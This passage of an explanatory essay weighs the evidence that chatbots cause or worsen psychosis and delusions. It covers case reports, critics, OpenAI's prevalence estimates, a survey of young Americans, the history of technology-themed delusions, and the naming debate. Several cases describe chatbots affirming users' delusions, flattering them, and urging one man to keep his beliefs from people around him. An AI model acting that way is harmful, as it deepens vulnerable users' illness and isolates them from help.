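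Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. But they also conclude from the logs that it clearly helped the first set to form. Both readings are possible, since she could become psychotic with little encouragement but had received plenty during the first episode.

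Other early reports are similarly complicated by drugs or possible physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the drugs are enough to explain the onset. The case in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also involved drug-induced psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a low fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

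### A patient with no known history

In August 2026, Østergaard and colleagues, including the treating psychiatrist, posted a preprint about a Danish man in his twenties. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not take drugs, and his physical examination and blood tests were normal. If they are right that ChatGPT contributed to his illness, the danger extends beyond people prone to psychosis, who were the subject of Østergaard's 2023 editorial.

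The man had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks while he worked on his master's thesis. About three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*. He began writing to it more intensively. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots in a force as old as the universe. He thought the movement could predict stock markets and so protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

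His family noticed a change eight weeks before the admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve slightly, then got worse again. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, expecting a major stock market event, until the security and intelligence service asked him to leave. A few days later he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He compared himself to Winston Churchill.

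He agreed to enter a closed ward but became agitated that night and threw water at a doctor. Staff detained him under the Mental Health Act and injected him with a sedative against his will. He left on the fifth day against staff advice, with a prescription for an antipsychotic that he never took. Three weeks later he no longer had delusions. After three months he was emotionally fragile and full of self-doubt, and after seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

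In the emergency department, he had mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but staff did not pursue this. A search of his hospital notes would therefore have found a passing reference to ChatGPT at most. About six months after his discharge, he read an article in *Weekendavisen* on chatbots and delusions, which said the newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the complete log. This made the grandiose nature of his delusions fully apparent for the first time and settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

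The log is direct evidence, independent of the patient's memory, that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions. The timing is also consistent with ChatGPT having helped cause them, since the diary upload came about four weeks before his family noticed a change. Lost sleep, which Østergaard had proposed as one way chatbots could lead to mania, probably played little part, since the man's smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. In other respects, he resembles the hypothetical patient Østergaard described in 2023, who planned to save the planet and emailed Al Gore.

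But he was also under heavy stress. A close relative was dying, both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, he had a thesis to finish, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known family history. Giving a chatbot 200 pages of diary may itself have been an early symptom, like the showers Sarma's patient takes.

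His hospital stay is also ambiguous evidence. He kept writing to ChatGPT there and it kept confirming his beliefs, yet he seemed to improve, which suggests that the chatbot was not sustaining the episode. But he later said that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged. The preprint does not give the date he stopped using ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell whether the delusions faded soon afterwards.

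The man told *Weekendavisen* that several factors were involved, but that "if I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened". His psychiatrist and Østergaard say they fully agree, but acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened without it. The patient cannot know either, and he made the connection publicly only after reading about similar cases. His remark in the emergency department shows that he did not get the whole idea from the newspaper, though reading it may have made him surer. Østergaard was also assessing a case that supported his own hypothesis.

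The Danish patient's case is stronger evidence than Ms. A's that a chatbot can act as a catalyst, because he did not have her psychiatric history, medication or sleepless nights. Her relapse showed a continuing vulnerability that was not evident from her first episode alone. Seven months is too short to rule out the same vulnerability in him, since a first manic episode can be the beginning of bipolar disorder. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, the argument that ChatGPT caused the first will look considerably weaker.

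## Where critics say the warning was not borne out

In August 2025, the news site PsyPost ran Dolan's article on Østergaard under a headline ending "two years later it appears he was right". Its evidence was press stories, the emails Østergaard had received and the growing readership of his editorial. One story, from Rolling Stone, described a teacher's partner who believed ChatGPT was a divine mentor. The chatbot gave him titles such as "river walker" and urged him to outgrow his human relationships. Dolan cited no clinician who had examined any of these people.

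In February 2026, Kumari and Otermans wrote in the British Journal of Psychiatry that chatbot psychosis was "no longer just a hypothesis". They relied on media reports and personal accounts, and cited a 2025 preprint by Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues. They also wrote that the idea now deserved rigorous testing, which seems inconsistent with calling it more than a hypothesis. After the Vanderbilt study came out that October, Dolan (2026) drew the more modest conclusion stated in the title of *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*.

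Critics argue that the cases are rare, that nobody has shown that chatbots caused them, that delusions about machines are old, and that "AI psychosis" is the wrong name. Some of these objections apply to what Østergaard wrote in 2023, and others only to how the press later interpreted it.

### How rare the cases are

John Torous, who treats psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Harvard that when he began reading about AI psychosis, he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. He is comfortable calling it "very rare" for a chatbot to set off psychosis in someone with no history of it. He also says his field generally agrees that people are not coming to hospital saying "AI caused this".

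That last observation is weaker than it sounds, because clinicians may be missing cases. People with delusions often don't think they are ill, let alone that a chatbot made them ill. The Danish student did mention ChatGPT in the emergency department, but staff did not follow it up. There seems to be no survey of how often psychiatrists ask about chatbots, but Kumari and Otermans mention calls for them to start asking routinely, which suggests that many do not. Torous himself co-wrote a letter, *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?* (Keshavan, Torous and Yassin, 2026), which the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises as highlighting "significant but underrecognized risks".

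Other clinicians, including those at Vanderbilt, have seen more cases. Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that leading psychiatrists had seen dozens of patients or reviewed their files within nine months. One psychiatrist had treated 12 in hospital and three more as outpatients. Dozens is few for a country the size of the United States, and a psychiatrist who becomes known for such cases will probably attract more.

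The largest number in the debate comes from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) initially estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues apply the percentage of users to ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users and get about 560,000 people. They caution that nobody outside the company has validated the figure, and that they cannot tell whether it reflects psychosis in general or delusions associated with AI.

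OpenAI's figure of half a million people a week, or 0.07%, is a share of users, while Torous's clinic sees patients, so comparing the two does not show that hospitals are missing nearly everyone. By coincidence, 0.07% is also the share of Danish psychiatric patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them. The Danish researchers searched almost three years of notes on people already in psychiatric care for signs of that harm. OpenAI checked everyone who used one product in one week, most of them presumably healthy, for signs of illness, whatever the cause. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and types a paranoid message can therefore count towards OpenAI's figure even if ChatGPT handles the message well.

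The weekly figure for ChatGPT users showing signs of psychosis or mania would not be zero even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, because among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic in any given week. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often the same symptoms occur in similar people who do not use chatbots. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may show signs week after week.

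False alarms are a further problem, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 in every million users show such signs and the system detects 160 of them. If it also wrongly flags 540 of the other 999,800, it will report 700 per million, or 0.07%. More than three-quarters of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the system was wrong about only one in 1,850 users without such signs. The system may also miss people who do not reveal their delusions in the chat. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

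The 2023 editorial gave no numbers, so none of these figures contradicts it. But they give little support to the fear Østergaard later expressed to Aarhus University that the problem is "more common than most people think".

### Whether chatbots cause psychosis or worsen it

In their 2026 *Lancet Psychiatry* review, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues found support for the idea that chatbots amplify delusions in users who are already vulnerable. They found it unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in someone without that vulnerability. Kumari and Otermans had cited an earlier preprint by many of the same researchers, so their phrase "no longer just a hypothesis" is safer as a claim that chatbots worsen existing delusions than as a claim that they cause new illness.

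This weakens the press's version of the warning more than Østergaard's own. A first episode in someone prone to psychosis would be a new-onset case and would still fit his warning. But doctors often learn that someone was prone to psychosis only when that person falls ill. Anyone who becomes psychotic after using a chatbot can look vulnerable in hindsight, which makes it very hard to refute the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people. To test that claim, researchers would have to assess vulnerability before the illness began.

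Torous is also cautious because, even where a chatbot seems to have been the catalyst, he says the person has often been up all night and withdrawn from other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. But if the conversations kept the person awake and the lack of sleep brought on the psychosis, the conversations were still a cause, through exhaustion instead of flattery. Østergaard himself suggested this route for mania. Torous's point is stronger if the sleeplessness came first and was an early sign of the illness, like the showers of Sarma's patient.

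Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link but wanted it tested. After his group's study of patient records, he said that such a link was difficult to prove and that researchers would have to approach it from many angles. His certainty deserves little weight because it grew out of a gut feeling.

A University of North Carolina survey adds information about people without a diagnosis. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux questioned 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and analysed the answers of 952 (*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, 2026). They used a 21-item screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they caused, and classed people who scored 20 or more for distress as being at elevated risk of psychosis. This is a loose criterion, which 28% of the sample met, and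 only a clinician's assessment can establish high risk.

The at-risk group was no more likely to have tried generative AI, but those who used it did so differently.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk (241) | Low risk (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Started six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Typically spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
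| Saw it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Saw it as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Saw it as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |

The difference in session length was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists longer use among the differences. This matters because Torous considers very long conversations, running to thousands of messages, a real risk. But the question was about typical sessions, so it would have missed an occasional all-night one.

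Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI, including paranoid thoughts about it and using it to reinforce grandiose beliefs. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the at-risk group agreed with each item. The questionnaires may account for part of the link with psychosis risk. Someone who reports odd and distressing thoughts on one form is likely to report odd thoughts about AI on another, as they might about their neighbours.

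This was a cross-sectional survey, which measures everything at one point in time. It can show that heavy use and symptoms go together, and roughly how often, but not which came first. Frequent chatting may have strengthened unusual beliefs, or people troubled by such beliefs may have turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else to tell. Loneliness could also have led to both. The volunteers came from an online platform that pays people to take surveys, so the percentages may not hold for all young Americans. To learn which comes first, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether chatbot use changes before symptoms do. A trial that randomly assigned some people to use chatbots less would be better still.

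### Old delusions and new machines

People have incorporated new technology into their delusions for more than two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* begins its history in 1810 with James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom", a machine worked by magnetically charged gases, was controlling him. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who blamed "influencing machines" for their thoughts and movements. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of influence and control after the arrival of radio and television. Doctors reported a delusion about the internet in 1997.

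In the largest recent group in the review, 104 of 201 American patients with delusions had delusions about technology. The odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024, mostly before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, the odds would triple over eight years, though the uncertainty range runs from an 8% increase to an almost ninefold one.

Psychiatrists call this pattern pathoplasticity, meaning that culture supplies the content of a delusion while the underlying illness stays much the same. The review includes particularly strong evidence for this, since several researchers described patients who had delusions about the internet without ever having used it. Using the technology cannot have caused those delusions. Østergaard also thought the opacity of chatbots invited paranoia, but that part of his argument is older than chatbots. In 2010, Hirjak and Fuchs listed concealed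 mechanisms among the features that make modern technology prominent in psychosis.

However, the historical studies counted delusional themes among people who were already ill, so they cannot show whether the number of ill people changed or rule out that a technology makes some people ill. The review includes a 2011 report by Nitzan and colleagues on three previously well people who developed internet-related psychosis, in whom loneliness or a recent loss seemed to play a part. The argument that chatbots are no different from earlier technologies depends on how closely they resemble a technology like radio.

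On that point, Torous sides with those who are worried. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television only works in one direction. A chatbot "really does talk to you", he says, and can confirm an unreasonable thought or express love for the user. Au Yeung and colleagues think earlier technologies could not produce the resulting loop between user and chatbot. People have always been able to produce such a loop with each other, and psychiatry has long had a term, folie à deux, for a delusion that two people share. But a chatbot, unlike most companions, is available at any hour and will discuss the same idea for weeks.

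Nielsen and Osler describe much of the supposedly new phenomenon as "old wine in new bottles", but they also make an exception for this relationship. They suggest, on theoretical grounds, that a chatbot can give users the feeling of sharing a reality with someone while they settle into an increasingly private one. They call this "existential drift" and say that it need not involve delusions or amount to psychosis.

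Unlike a radio, a chatbot can disagree with a user's delusion. In a sample conversation published by OpenAI, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests contacting a friend or a professional. According to OpenAI's automated scoring, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI set the standard and scored the results itself, and a good reply may still fail to help, since delusions by definition resist evidence. But a chatbot's ability to reply does not always harm the patient, and its effect depends on what the developer trains the model to do.

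### Whether "AI psychosis" is the right name

Most reported cases involve delusions but few other signs of psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reports with the symptoms listed in the two main diagnostic manuals. Hallucinations were rare, and classic disordered thinking was not prominent. People withdrew from friends and family but stayed intensely sociable with the chatbot, unlike patients who lose interest in all company. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

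The objection hardly applies to Østergaard's warning, which was about delusions. It also does not rule out the term "psychosis", since delusional disorder, which Nielsen and Osler mention among the psychotic disorders, consists mainly of delusions. The pattern may also partly reflect who collected the cases. A journalist with a chat log can see a strange belief growing, but would easily miss a hallucination that the user never typed.

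Torous makes the more practical complaint that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved. He wrote his Lancet typology with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux to separate the different situations, and he calls the catalyst role the "truest form" of AI psychosis. Only three of Vanderbilt's 28 cases would meet his stricter definition, so even psychiatrists who agree on every patient can differ on whether AI psychosis is rare, depending on the definition they use.

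Nielsen and Osler reject delusions involving chatbots as a new diagnostic category. They borrow the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are different forms of experience with the same content. Similarly, schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead a patient to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but these conditions may need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions all feature a chatbot could hide that difference.

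A category based on cause would avoid this problem, because it would include only people whose illness a chatbot had brought on or worsened. But it would require causal evidence, which is still missing. Au Yeung had earlier proposed the very broad definition that Nielsen and Osler criticise. In 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues chose the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it describes a connection without claiming a cause.

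They still see advantages in formal recognition. Gaming disorder, which entered the World Health Organization's classification in 2018, drew attention to problems that doctors might otherwise have missed. Agreed criteria would let researchers count the same thing, and regulators could log cases as they log drug side effects. But Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnosis could turn anecdotes into an official illness too early, add to stigma and draw attention away from other harms. Doctors can also already record AI use as something that set off or prolonged a familiar disorder. The Danish student's psychiatrist had to read the chat log but could diagnose a manic episode with psychotic symptoms without a new category.

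Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history" from their patients, whether or not the diagnosis is adopted. If clinics such as Torous's did this with every new patient, they could begin to tell whether cases are rare or are being missed because nobody asks.
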